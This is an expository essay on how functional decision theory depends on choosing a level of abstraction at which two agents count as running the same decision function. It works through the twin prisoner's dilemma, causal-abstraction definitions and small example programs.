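# Choosing the level of abstraction at which two decision processes count as identical

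## Why functional decision theory needs a level of description

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) as an alternative to two older theories. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal consequences, and evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. FDT is based on the agent's decision function, the rule that leads her from her situation to her choice. The same function may run in more than one place, such as in a copy of her or in the head of somebody who predicts her by working through her reasoning. An FDT agent picks the output that would be best if it appeared in all of those places at once.

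The advice functional decision theory (FDT) gives depends on which systems count as computing the agent's decision function. Two people or two programs can make the same choice for the same reasons even though the events in their brains or processors have almost nothing in common. Whether they run the same function depends on how much detail we include when describing each one. Choosing a level of abstraction means deciding which differences between computations to ignore, and FDT gives no advice about other agents until someone has chosen that level.

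### The twin prisoner's dilemma

Yudkowsky and Soares open with a case where the choice of level seems obvious. An agent and her psychological twin sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each must cooperate or defect, with payoffs in dollars that stand for utility. Each knows that the other reasons just as she does, from "the same considerations".

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
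| Agent cooperates | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, twin $1,001,000 |
| Agent defects | Agent $1,001,000, twin $0 | $1,000 each |

A CDT agent reasons that her choice cannot affect her twin's. If the twin cooperates, defecting pays her $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000; if the twin defects, it pays $1,000 instead of nothing. She gains $1,000 either way, so she defects. Her twin reasons the same way, and each gets $1,000. An EDT agent cooperates because her cooperation would be excellent evidence that her twin had cooperated too. An FDT agent also cooperates, but for a different reason. She takes her twin to be following the same reasoning as she is, and asks what that reasoning should conclude. She therefore leaves out the two outcomes in which the twins choose differently, and compares the $1,000,000 she gets if the reasoning ends in cooperation with the $1,000 she gets if it ends in defection.

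Many philosophers think the CDT agent is right. Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, grants in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that twins who cooperate fare better than twins who defect, but maintains that each of them ought to defect. Someone who wants agents to cooperate, he suggests, could build CDT agents who care what happens to each other. On his view the problem of levels hardly arises, because one twin's act has no effect on the other, however the two are described. It hardly arises for EDT either, since EDT requires only a correlation, whatever its source, while FDT requires the twins to be running the same function.

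The formulas make the difference visible. Let $V$ be the agent's utility, $P$ her probability distribution, $x$ what she has observed, and $G$ a graph whose arrows say which variables depend on which. An intervention, written $\mathrm{do}$, sets a variable to a value by force, whatever its usual causes say, and then recomputes everything downstream of it. EDT maximises $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{Act}=a, x]$, ordinary conditional expectation. CDT maximises $\mathbb{E}[V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{Act}=a), x]$, an intervention on the physical act. FDT recommends

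$$\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=\underset{a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[V \mid \mathrm{do}(\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)=a)\big].$$

In functional decision theory, the agent intervenes on a variable for the output of her own decision function, given her beliefs and observations. In the twin case, arrows run from that variable to her choice and to her twin's, so setting it changes both. *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) states the rule as choosing the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". It is a question-and-answer exchange from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supported the work.

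FDT's recommendation then depends on what counts as an instance, which the formula doesn't determine because $G$ is one of its inputs. A CDT agent also needs a graph, but Judea Pearl's work on causal inference explains how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has shown how to infer the non-causal arrows FDT also needs. They call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of their theory, and they leave open whether Pearl's framework can solve it.

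### Subjunctive dependence

They call the relation behind those extra arrows subjunctive dependence. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both subjunctively depends on that function. The standard illustration is a pair of calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each working out 6288 + 1048. If one shows 7336, an observer can be fairly sure that the other will too, even if the two differ in design. The calculators don't need a shared history either. If humans and aliens at opposite ends of the universe had each discovered arithmetic and built a calculator, the outputs would still agree.

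A scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays depends on it causally, and therefore subjunctively, because Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, their colours do not depend on each other, since the Tokyo calculator would still be pink had the scribe bought a green one. A dependence claim is a statement that some other process would have behaved differently had an agent's decision function given another output. An FDT agent has to get these claims right, because she is to imagine changes in all and only the things that subjunctively depend on her decision procedure.

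A footnote to the definition leaves open what function both calculators depend on. To simplify the exposition, Yudkowsky and Soares posit a logical object that decision-makers implement, but one could as well say that the decision-makers depend on each other. They remain agnostic about the metaphysical status of computations, which is reasonable. But if each agent implemented one definite abstract object, there would be a fact about whether two agents implement the same one. Without that assumption, the definition needs another account of when two agents compute the same function, and it does not include one.

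An experiment can't easily show which physical systems would change if a function's output were different. Logic determines what a function returns for a given input, so supposing a different output means supposing something impossible, which philosophers call a counterpossible. An experimenter can press different keys on a calculator, but can't make 6288 + 1048 equal 3159 to see which calculators would then display 3159. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT, though they point out that mathematicians reason comfortably enough about conjectures that may turn out false.

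### How much has to match

The right level of description looks obvious for calculators because their makers have settled it. A calculator is for arithmetic, its keys are the inputs and its display is the output, so the wiring does not matter. Agents come with no such specification, and the literature on FDT describes them at several levels.

The twins share the same considerations, but the dilemma doesn't specify that their neurons match. It would be the same dilemma if one twin had recovered from a small stroke by using different brain tissue for the same reasoning. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, who fills a box according to her forecast of the agent's choice, has less in common with the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that she does not literally implement the agent's decision function but has an accurate representation of it, which might be a mental model, notes on scratch paper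 or a computer simulation.

Their formalism is much stricter than either description. The variable $\mathrm{FDT}(P,G,x)$ is indexed by the agent's own beliefs and observations, so an agent with a different $P$ has a different variable. They apply this strictness at least once, in their analysis of an agent who may have a lesion that makes her like smoking. They give her two possible utility functions, one of which values smoking at minus one dollar, and conclude that this small difference in taste is enough to make two distinct decision functions she could be running.

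Elsewhere, Yudkowsky and Soares accept far larger differences. Ten people must each decide whether to spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 only if all ten vote. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if the ten follow FDT, each will see that the others reason symmetrically, and will vote. They also say that an agent who hates the gym should treat this week's decision and next week's as linked, provided there are "no relevant differences" between them. But the ten voters have different memories, and next week's gym-goer has a week of experience that this week's lacks. Read strictly, the formula gives all of them separate variables. The graph must specify whether a change in one variable carries over to another, so whoever draws it needs to know which differences are relevant, and a level of abstraction specifies this.

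Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, define the boundary of the algorithm differently. They think of an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm "combined with credences and utilities", where credences are degrees of belief. The algorithm thus takes beliefs and values as inputs, and two agents who disagree about almost everything could still share it. Their FDT agent cooperates because her twin runs "a close approximation of" her own procedure, and they add that other systems may run the same algorithm "or a very similar" one. They say that FDT needs a notion of functional similarity between distinct algorithms, that no full theory of it exists, and that the verdicts in their own examples are clear without one. The last point is fair for twins, but it gives little guidance for agents who are less alike.

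The notion broadened between versions of *Cheating Death in Damascus*. In the 2017 version, a character called Death predicts where a man will be by running a copy or near copy of the man's decision procedure. In Levinstein and Soares's later revision for *The Journal of Philosophy*, Death simply consults a reliable appointment book, whose entries still depend on what the man's procedure outputs. But a predictor who goes by eye colour alone does not depend on the agent's algorithm, however good the statistics. Many cases fall between the copy and the eye colour, and the revised paper again leaves the general theory for later.

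Critics have had to supply their own account of what a decision algorithm is. In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, Kocurek remarks that FDT's advocates say little about this, and takes a decision algorithm to be a rule that encodes an agent's deliberative dispositions. Formally, it is a function that assigns an expected value to each option in each decision situation. This notion is coarse because CDT itself counts as one such algorithm, so everyone disposed to choose by CDT's formula runs it, whatever goes on inside them. In a footnote, Kocurek sets aside a finer notion on which several algorithms could produce the same pairs of inputs and outputs. Kocurek also points out that most people have no introspective access to their own decision-making, so they do not know which function represents it. Such an agent would have difficulty checking whether a stranger's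 function is the same as hers.

Schwarz's reading has even broader effects, because the agent supposes that *FDT* recommends an act, which would change the behaviour of every FDT agent in history. In his counterexample to FDT, a man is deciding whether to have children. He is sure that having them would make him miserable, but he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against procreating, the man might well not exist, and he values existing, even if he is miserable. FDT therefore recommends that he procreate.

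A defender might answer that father and son had different beliefs and therefore different variables in the formula. But by the same reasoning, the ten voters' decision processes would also count as different, and the voters' cooperation is supposed to be one of FDT's attractions. To count the voters' processes as identical but not the father's and son's, the defender needs a principled account of which differences matter, one that doesn't select them for giving the preferred verdict.

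One could try to avoid these problems by comparing source code. The LessWrong post *dissolving confusion around functional decision theory* treats decision theory as being about which source code an agent should be running, and defines subjunctive dependence in those terms. This criterion is definite, but a reader who summarised the post for a newsletter called it imperfect because FDT should apply to humans as well. Even for machines, source code is not a neutral starting point. *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* observes that calling some running code an "agent" already abstracts from its loops, function calls and arithmetic.

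### One pair of agents under two descriptions

Suppose two companies, unknown to each other, each write a program to play the twin dilemma. One program runs on a phone and the other on a mainframe, and they share no machine instructions. But both programs list the four outcomes, consider what the other player is likely to conclude, weigh the same reasons and apply FDT. Each program has a full description of the other.

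If the two programs are described by their machine code, they count as different functions, so the graph has one variable for the phone program's function and another for the mainframe's, with no arrow between them. When the phone program intervenes on its own variable, the chance that the mainframe cooperates does not change. Defecting is worth $1,000 more whatever that chance is, so the phone program defects, as a CDT agent would.

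If the two programs are described by their reasons, they count as identical. The graph now has a single node for the outputs of both programs. Setting it to "cooperate" yields $1,000,000 and setting it to "defect" yields $1,000, so the phone program cooperates. Only the description has changed, not the machines, the payoffs or the decision theory.

Perhaps the phone program could hedge. The journal version of *Cheating Death in Damascus* allows an agent to be unsure which graph is correct and to weight the expected utilities by her credence in each. Let $q$ be the credence in the graph with the merged node. Cooperating beats defecting by $999,000 on that graph and loses to it by $1,000 on the other, so the expected advantage of cooperating is

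$$999{,}000\,q-1{,}000\,(1-q)=1{,}000{,}000\,q-1{,}000,$$

which is positive once $q$ exceeds one in a thousand. With payoffs this lopsided, a faint suspicion of twinhood is enough. The hedge only makes sense, however, if one of the graphs is correct. An agent can be unsure whether a distance is five miles or six. She cannot sensibly be unsure whether it is *really* in miles or in kilometres, and if the level of abstraction resembles a unit of measurement, there is nothing for $q$ to be a probability of.

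Extreme levels of description do not help either. With enough physical detail, no two systems match, not even two copies of one program on neighbouring machines, and FDT loses the cooperation that made it attractive. If the description has too little detail, every agent who does what seems best to her runs the same function, and the choices of strangers appear to depend on hers. The useful levels lie in between, and the cases that follow raise three questions about them. What does a mapping from one computation to another establish about how the two depend on each other? What, if anything, fixes the level at which they should be compared? If nothing outside the agent fixes it, may she choose the level herself?

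## Two programs that make the same choice by different computations

Whether a phone program and a mainframe program count as the same function can depend on how they are described. Researchers who study causal models have defined when a coarse description of a system is correct, and their definitions make precise what it means for two programs to match at some level. The definitions are easiest to follow on programs small enough to check by hand.

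Suppose three programs play the twin prisoner's dilemma. Each program reads $r$, the payoff to each player if both cooperate, and $p$, the payoff to each if both defect. Both payoffs are whole numbers from 0 to 3, and they are never equal.

- Program A subtracts $p$ from $r$ as it reads them, stores only the difference $d$, and cooperates if $d$ is greater than zero.
- Program B stores both numbers in binary and compares their digits from the top. At the first place where the digits differ, it sets a flag to 1 if $r$ has the larger digit and to 0 if $p$ has. It cooperates if the flag is 1.
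- Program K always cooperates.

With $r=3$ and $p=1$, A stores 2 and cooperates. B compares 11 with 01, finds that the first digits are 1 and 0, sets its flag to 1 and cooperates. Both make the comparison that an FDT agent makes against her twin. K also cooperates, but makes no comparison. An observer who watches only this game cannot tell the three programs apart.

### Programs as causal models

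A structural causal model is a set of variables with equations that say how each is fixed by the others. In the version that Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, use, some variables get their values from outside the model, and a full set of these outside values is a context. For the three programs, a context is a pair of payoffs, and there are twelve of them (sixteen pairs minus four ties). Write $[\ldots]$ for 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false, and let $c=1$ mean "cooperate". Then the models of A and B are

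$$\text{A:}\quad d=r-p,\quad c=[d>0]\qquad\qquad \text{B:}\quad f=[r>p],\quad c=f,$$

where $f$ is the flag. The equation for $f$ hides the search through the digits, which will matter later.

Here, an intervention forces a variable to a value by replacing its equation. To force $d=-1$ in A, we replace the equation $d=r-p$ with $d=-1$ and leave the other equation alone. A then defects, although $r$ is still 3 and $p$ is still 1. An engineer could do this to a running program by pausing it after the subtraction, overwriting one location in memory and letting it continue. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that every computational model used to explain a system has some causal interpretation of this kind. In a Turing machine, for instance, the variables are the cells of the tape, and an intervention holds a cell at one value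 so that the machine can't rewrite it.

A model also needs a list of the interventions it allows. Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, imagine a room with a window and two light bulbs, and an experimenter who can remove the bulbs but cannot reach the switch or cover the window. She can therefore force either bulb to be dark, but not the whole room. The list of allowed interventions determines how strict a test two models must pass to count as matching.

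### The commuting condition

Now take a coarser model, H, with only two variables: $h$, which records whether $r$ exceeds $p$, and the choice $c$.

$$\text{H:}\quad h=[r>p],\quad c=h$$

An abstraction map $\tau$ takes each state of a detailed model to a state of a coarser one. For A the map is $\tau(d,c)=([d>0],\,c)$, which keeps the sign of the difference and discards its size. For B it is $\tau(f,c)=(f,c)$, which only renames the flag.

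Rubenstein and colleagues give a test of whether such a map respects causes as well as states. They work with probabilities over contexts. Let $P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}$ be the distribution over states of the low-level model after intervention $i$, and $P_H$ the same for the high-level model. The high-level model is an exact transformation of the low-level one if there is a second map, $\omega$, from low-level interventions to high-level ones, such that

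$$\tau\big(P_L^{\mathrm{do}(i)}\big)=P_H^{\mathrm{do}(\omega(i))}\qquad\text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

Intervening on the low-level model and then mapping the outcome to the high-level model must give the same result as mapping the intervention to the high-level model and carrying it out there. Every high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one low-level intervention, and if one low-level intervention is part of a larger one, the same must hold of their high-level counterparts.

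Their example of a failure is total cholesterol. Researchers once treated it as a cause of heart disease, and their experiments contradicted each other. The total is the sum of LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk, and HDL cholesterol, which lowers it. Two diets can raise the total by the same amount and have opposite effects on the heart, so no equation that calculates the risk from the total alone is right for both. The total is a valid measurement, but it omits the difference between LDL and HDL, which affects the disease.

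A's map discards the size of $d$, which is harmless because A's choice depends only on the sign. Discarding the size does matter for a program in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) that finds the larger of two numbers. The program takes inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, stores $\max(x_1-x_2, 0)$, $\max(x_2-x_1, 0)$ and $x_1+x_2$, and returns half their total. The coarse version stores one bit for whether $x_1$ is at least as large as $x_2$, and returns $x_1$ or $x_2$ accordingly. The two versions agree on every input, and Geiger and colleagues present the reduction as an exact abstraction. But suppose an engineer runs the detailed program on 1 and 5 and overwrites the two stored differences with 2 and 0, their values for inputs 3 and 1. The detailed program then returns $(2+0+6)/2=4$, while the coarse one, with its bit set to match, returns 1. The commuting condition fails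 because the detailed program uses the size of the difference as well as its sign.

### What exact transformations let through

Beckers and Halpern think exact transformation is too easy to satisfy, and their first complaint is about the probabilities. Suppose the payoffs are certain to be 3 and 1, the only intervention on the list is to do nothing, and we map every state of A to the state K is actually in. K then counts as an exact transformation of A, and the reverse mapping makes A an exact transformation of K. With a short enough list of interventions and a narrow enough distribution, any two models pass the test. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a related case, in which a coarse model still passes after losing the causal link between two of its variables.

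One repair is to require that the condition hold for every distribution over contexts. Beckers and Halpern call a transformation that meets this requirement uniform. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) replies that the complaint does not apply to its framework, because consistency under interventions is a separate requirement there and no choice of probabilities can hide a violation of it.

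The repair does not resolve the second complaint. Take two variables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1. In the first model, $X_2$ copies $X_1$. In the second, each variable gets its value from a separate outside source. Let the first model allow only interventions that set $X_1$, and let the second allow only interventions that set both variables together to the same value. After any allowed intervention, the two variables agree in both models, so each model is a uniform transformation of the other. Beckers and Halpern grant that the models work the same way under those interventions, but $X_2$ depends on $X_1$ only in the first model.

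### Abstraction, strong and constructive

The trouble there comes from the freedom to pick $\omega$. Beckers and Halpern remove that freedom by letting $\tau$ determine which interventions correspond. For example, forcing $d=-1$ in A leaves two possible states, one for each choice. The map $\tau$ sends them to the two states of H in which $h=0$, so forcing $d=-1$ corresponds to forcing $h=0$. If the mapped states are not exactly those that some high-level intervention allows, the low-level intervention has no counterpart and is left out of the test. We write $\omega_\tau$ for the resulting map of interventions.

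A high-level model is then a $\tau$-abstraction of a low-level one if three things hold. The map $\tau$ must reach every high-level state. The allowed high-level interventions must be exactly the counterparts of the allowed low-level ones. And there must be a map $\tau_U$ from the low-level contexts onto the high-level ones such that, for every context $u$ and every allowed intervention $i$,

$$\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big)=M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\,\omega_\tau(i)\big).$$

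Here $M(u,i)$ is the state that model $M$ ends up in. This is the same commuting condition, applied to each context separately and without probabilities. The requirement that $\tau$ reach every high-level state stops the coarse model from containing more than the detailed one. Without it, one could add a master switch to the coarse model and let everything behave arbitrarily when the switch is off. The model would still satisfy the condition as long as nothing at the low level turned the switch off.

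A strong $\tau$-abstraction must meet the condition for every low-level intervention that has a high-level counterpart, and every high-level intervention must have a low-level counterpart. Beckers and Halpern give an example of a sensible model that fails this test. The low-level model records an object's mass, velocity and height, and the high-level model records only its kinetic and potential energy. If an intervention fixes only the mass, any pair of energies is still possible with a suitable velocity and height, so by the definition it corresponds to doing nothing at the high level. But a heavier object at the same speed and height has more of both energies, so the energy model is not a strong abstraction. It is still a $\tau$-abstraction if the only allowed interventions set mass, velocity and height together.

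Constructive abstraction also requires the low-level variables to fall into separate clusters, one for each high-level variable, though some may be left over. Each high-level variable must take its value from its own cluster alone. As *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) points out, the maps from clusters to variables completely determine $\tau$, so a modeller can specify $\tau$ one cluster at a time. Beckers and Halpern expect this to be the most useful notion in practice. They also conjecture that every strong abstraction is constructive, perhaps under a few minor technical conditions. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes strong abstractions that are not constructive, but these may narrow the conjecture without refuting it, since Beckers and Halpern did not specify the conditions.

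H is a constructive abstraction of A. The cluster for $h$ contains only $d$, and the cluster for the choice contains only the choice. If $d$ can be any integer from −3 to 3, there are 24 interventions: doing nothing, seven on $d$, two on the choice and fourteen on both. With twelve payoff pairs, that makes 288 comparisons, and A passes all of them because its choice depends only on the sign of $d$. H is also a constructive abstraction of B, because B's model and H differ only in the name of the flag.

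K is harder to map, because its only variable is its choice, and a constructive map needs a separate cluster for $h$. To supply one, suppose the machine that runs K also keeps a log, $m$, of whether $r$ exceeds $p$, which K never reads, and that we map $m$ to $h$. The table shows what happens to each program when $r=3$ and $p=1$.

| Program | Forced value | State of the program | Mapped to H | What H predicts |
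|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | $d=2$, cooperates | $h=1$, cooperates | $h=1$, cooperates |
| A | $d=-1$ | $d=-1$, defects | $h=0$, defects | $h=0$, defects |
| B | none | flag 1, cooperates | $h=1$, cooperates | $h=1$, cooperates |
| B | flag = 0 | flag 0, defects | $h=0$, defects | $h=0$, defects |
| K | none | $m=1$, cooperates | $h=1$, cooperates | $h=1$, cooperates |
| K | $m=0$ | $m=0$, cooperates | $h=0$, cooperates | $h=0$, **defects** |

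K passes while nobody interferes but fails once somebody changes the log. The label $m$ is accurate, since it is 1 exactly when $r$ exceeds $p$, but nothing K does depends on it. *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) makes the same distinction between an observer labelling a system's states and the system's dynamics preserving the transitions between those labelled states, and counts only the second as computation.

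One could also distinguish K from A and B without changing K's memory, by setting $r=1$ and $p=3$. A and B would defect and K would cooperate. But a game in which both players do better when both defect is not a prisoner's dilemma. In every genuine prisoner's dilemma K behaves exactly as A does, and only the forced value distinguishes them. The difference matters to an FDT agent, who gains by cooperating with a twin but only loses money by cooperating with K, which would have cooperated anyway. Whether she can detect the difference depends on whether her description of K covers games and internal states that K will never encounter.

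### The same two programs, one level down

A and B match at the level of H. Now add some detail. Let H₂ have a variable for each of the two payoffs as the program holds them in memory, $R$ and $P$, as well as $h$ and the choice:

$$\text{H}_2\text{:}\quad R=r,\quad P=p,\quad h=[R>P],\quad c=h$$

To compare B with this model, we need the digits that B's first model left out. B holds two binary digits for $r$ and two for $p$. We map the first pair to $R$, the second pair to $P$, the flag to $h$ and B's choice to the choice in H₂. Under this mapping, H₂ is a constructive abstraction of B. For example, suppose an engineer overwrites both digits of $r$ with zeros while $p$ is still 1. B compares 00 with 01, finds the first digits equal and the second digit of $p$ larger, sets its flag to 0 and defects. In H₂, forcing $R=0$ also gives $h=0$ and defection. If she overwrites only the first digit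 of $r$ with a zero, $R$ could still be 0 or 1, so that change has no counterpart in H₂ and the test leaves it out. Forcing can produce a tie even though the inputs never do, and B's flag then stays at 0, as the equation for $h$ requires.

H₂ is not an abstraction of A of any kind. A has fourteen possible states (seven values of $d$ times two choices) and H₂ has sixty-four, so no map from A's states can reach them all. A keeps the difference between the payoffs but not the payoffs themselves. It stores $d=2$ both when the payoffs are 3 and 1 and when they are 2 and 0, so the same state would have to mean $R=3$ in the first case and $R=2$ in the second. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that, in general, if two inputs lead to the same internal state but need different high-level readings, the abstraction relation does not hold for that way of lining up the models. An engineer can make B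 act as if $r$ had fallen by three while leaving its record of $p$ unchanged, but lowering $d$ by three in A could mean either that $r$ fell or that $p$ rose.

So A and B are the same program at one level and different programs at the next. Both verdicts are correct, and they don't conflict, because they concern different models.

The verdict at the finer level is also somewhat fragile, because it depends on where the modeller takes the program to begin, which is a choice much like the choice of level. The verdict treats the payoffs as part of the context and is based on what each program holds after reading them. If the modeller had instead counted the two numbers A reads among A's own variables, she could have mapped them to $R$ and $P$, and A would have fitted H₂.

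Once B's model includes the digits, H is no longer a strong abstraction of it. H has no variable for the digits, so overwriting them counts as doing nothing at the high level, as fixing the mass did in the energy example, yet it can flip the flag. One therefore has to exclude interventions on the digits. The definition that Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt does this automatically, since it admits only low-level interventions on clusters that correspond to a high-level variable. Either way, the claim that A and B match at the level of H depends on which interventions are allowed.

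There is no mathematical reason to prefer H to H₂. Rubenstein and colleagues give no criterion for choosing among exact transformations of one model. Beckers and Halpern remark that what counts as an inessential difference is "to some extent in the eye of the beholder" and may depend on the application. This isn't a serious problem for a climate scientist or a cardiologist, since the purpose of the model usually determines how much detail she needs. It is a harder problem for an FDT agent, because her purpose is to get advice from the theory, and that advice changes with the level of abstraction, so her purpose doesn't determine which level to use.

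### Programs that agree on most inputs

Exact definitions are strict, and few real systems satisfy them. Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, maintain that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. Their running example is a climate model that reduces maps of wind and sea temperature over the Pacific to two coarse variables, one of whose states corresponds to El Niño. The model predicts well, but not perfectly. They therefore replace the demand that the two routes end in the same state with a measure of how far apart the two end states are:

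$$\min_{\tau_U}\ \max_{u,\,i}\ \mathrm{dist}\Big(\tau\big(M_L(u,i)\big),\ M_H\big(\tau_U(u),\omega_\tau(i)\big)\Big)$$

This measure is the worst case over contexts and interventions, under the most favourable matching of contexts. If it is at most $\alpha$, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with error $\alpha$. If it is zero, the abstraction is exact.

Suppose a faulty copy of A stores −3 whenever it should store 3. It chooses wrongly for one of the twelve payoff pairs, $r=3$ and $p=0$, where it defects and H cooperates. Let the distance be 1 if the choices differ and 0 if they agree. The worst-case distance is then 1, the maximum, and K with its unread log gets the same score. A measure that gives a nearly perfect copy of A the same score as a program that ignores the payoffs is not much use for comparing agents.

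Beckers and colleagues also define an average version for models with probabilities over contexts, which takes the expected distance over contexts under the worst intervention. If all twelve payoff pairs are equally likely, the faulty copy has an error of 1/12. K still has an error of 1, because when an intervention sets the log to 0, H defects in every context and K in none. For models that share the same variables, they offer a third measure, the probability that the error reaches a chosen size, and they say it extends to abstractions in the same way. This measure suits a modeller who can tolerate small errors but not large ones.

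The averages depend on the choice of distance and the probabilities of the games, as well as on the two programs. Beckers and colleagues deliberately leave the distance open, because researchers may differ in which variables they need to get right. The faulty copy's error is one in a thousand if $r=3$ and $p=0$ comes up once in a thousand games, but the copy never matches A if those payoffs come up in every game. An FDT agent faces one particular game, and she cannot tell from a low average error whether it is among the exceptions. The faulty copy does what A does when the payoffs are 3 and 1, but does the opposite when they are 3 and 0.

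A program can also store values close to A's but differ more from A in its choices. Suppose a version of A always stores a difference that is one too low. Unlike A, it defects whenever $r$ exceeds $p$ by exactly 1, which happens for three of the twelve pairs. Beckers and colleagues prove more generally that if one approximates a detailed model and then abstracts, the error bound may have to grow by some factor, because distances at the two levels need not be related. If one instead starts with an exact abstraction and then approximates the coarse model, the error stays within the original bound. Soares and Levinstein rely on the idea that an agent's twin may run a close approximation of her procedure, but two procedures can be close in their inner workings and still make different choices, and the choice is what the agent cares about.

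Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe another graded test, which researchers use on neural networks. An interchange intervention runs a program on one input but sets an internal variable to the value it would have had on a different input. For example, if A runs on 3 and 1 but $d$ is set to −2, its value for payoffs of 0 and 2, A defects. H also defects when $h$ is set to its value for payoffs of 0 and 2. The score is the share of such trials in which the two outputs agree. A scores 100 per cent. If all twelve pairs are equally likely to supply the substituted value, K, with its log, scores 50 per cent, because it always cooperates and H cooperates half the time. But if the trials draw only on genuine prisoner's dilemmas, the log is always 1, no trial sets it to 0, and K also scores 100 per cent. An interchange intervention uses only values that arise on some input, so a narrow range of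 inputs can hide the fact that a variable has no effect on the output.

### Shared structure and dependence

Suppose A runs on the phone and B on the mainframe, and both play with $r=3$ and $p=1$. Both programs fit H exactly. If we then force $d=-1$ on the phone, the phone defects, but the mainframe's flag is still 1 and the mainframe cooperates. This is consistent with both programs fitting H, because one map relates A to H and another relates B to H, and neither map describes how the machines affect each other. A shared high-level model shows that two systems have the same structure at that level, not that changing one would change the other.

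Changing the payoffs would change both programs' choices. If $r$ drops to 0, A and B both defect. Each program responds to the payoffs and not to the other program, just as two thermometers in one room both rise when someone lights the stove.

A defender of FDT could object that forcing $d=-1$ is the wrong kind of change. The engineer has broken one machine, and 3 minus 1 is still 2. An FDT agent instead supposes that the function itself gave a different output wherever it runs. This objection is fair, and it explains why the experiment on the phone does not refute FDT. It also explains why success in the abstraction test does not support FDT's dependence claims. Every intervention in the test is a local change to one machine or to a model of it. Representing the change the FDT agent supposes requires a single model of both machines in which one variable fixes both choices (a merged node),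 and the two separate maps to H do not supply that model.

The defender might go further and say that no extra step is needed, because A and B are subjunctively dependent by definition if they compute the same function at the level of H. But A and B do not match at the level of H₂, so the dependence would hold at one level and not at the other. This is odd if a dependence claim is supposed to be about what the mainframe would have done, since the answer would then depend on how finely somebody describes the phone.

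Beckers and Halpern's two small models show how hard it would be to settle the matter by testing. Let $X_1$ be the phone's choice and $X_2$ the mainframe's. In the first model $X_2$ depends on $X_1$, and in the second it does not. The models count as equivalent because the second allows only changes that set both choices to the same value. An FDT agent who has already decided that the two programs are one function considers only changes of that sort, so she would find the same results whether or not the mainframe's choice depended on the phone's.

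## Two copies of one program, treated as one agent or two

Suppose two phones running the same program play the twin prisoner's dilemma. The copies match at every level down to the individual instruction, but a modeller must still decide whether they are one agent acting in two places or two agents that always agree. Under FDT, each copy should act as if it were choosing for both. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, looks for another route to a similar conclusion in *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory*. He starts by asking when running code can accurately be described as an agent, and leaves aside what the copies should do.

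### Where to draw the boundary

In Wentworth's agent model, code outputs whatever maximises some objective given its input, regardless of how it finds that output. He considers such a model valid if the low-level details of its separate parts are independent once we know the high-level variables. For example, astronomers can treat two distant stars as points because, given each star's mass, position and momentum, the motion of the plasma in one carries almost no information about the motion of the plasma in the other.

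Two copies of a program fail this test if we model each as a separate agent. Both copies share the structure that the model leaves out, so learning it from one copy reveals it in the other. Wentworth compares them to two organisms of one species, whose genomes carry information about each other. In his terms, an agent model of a single copy leaks. If we draw the boundary around both copies and their source code, the shared structure lies inside it, and no second agent remains outside to be correlated with it. The pair must still maximise something to count as an agent, since a boundary around every running copy of an arbitrary script doesn't create one.

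We can put a number on the leak. Programs A and B from the previous section both cooperate exactly when $r$ exceeds $p$, but A subtracts and B compares digits. Let a designer toss a fair coin to choose between them and install the winner on both phones. Write $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the methods the two phones use, and $F$ for the input-output function, which is the same either way. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With $H$ for uncertainty, it is

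$$I(b_1;b_2\mid F)=H(b_1\mid F)-H(b_1\mid b_2,F)=1-0=1.$$

Someone who knows $F$ but not the method has one bit of uncertainty about the first phone, and looking inside the second phone removes it. If two designers independently choose their methods by tossing coins, looking inside the second phone removes nothing, and the mutual information is $1-1=0$. If the second designer instead copies the first one's method half the time and tosses a coin otherwise, the methods agree three times in four and the mutual information is about 0.19 bits.

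All of these phones make the same choices, but the criterion groups them differently. Copies from one designer leak a full bit when we model them separately, so they count as one agent. Phones from independent designers leak nothing, so each is its own agent, even if both coins happen to select subtraction and the phones end up with identical code. FDT would call both pairs twins, since Yudkowsky and Soares require no shared history even for calculators.

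Wentworth accepts the point about coincidence, saying in reply to a comment that low-level structures may happen to be identical, as two dice may land the same way, and that only a systematic correlation breaks the abstraction. He tests for one by comparing a direct and an indirect way of predicting one part from the other. If the phones have a single designer, learning directly that the first subtracts makes it certain that the second does too. The indirect prediction goes from the first phone's details to the high-level model, and from there to the second phone's details. It passes through $F$, which doesn't determine the method, so it leaves the chance that the second phone subtracts at one half. The two predictions disagree, so the abstraction fails. If the designers are independent, both predictions give one half. The test resembles the commuting condition for causal abstraction, but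 it compares inferences rather than interventions, so it can't show what changing one phone would do to the other.

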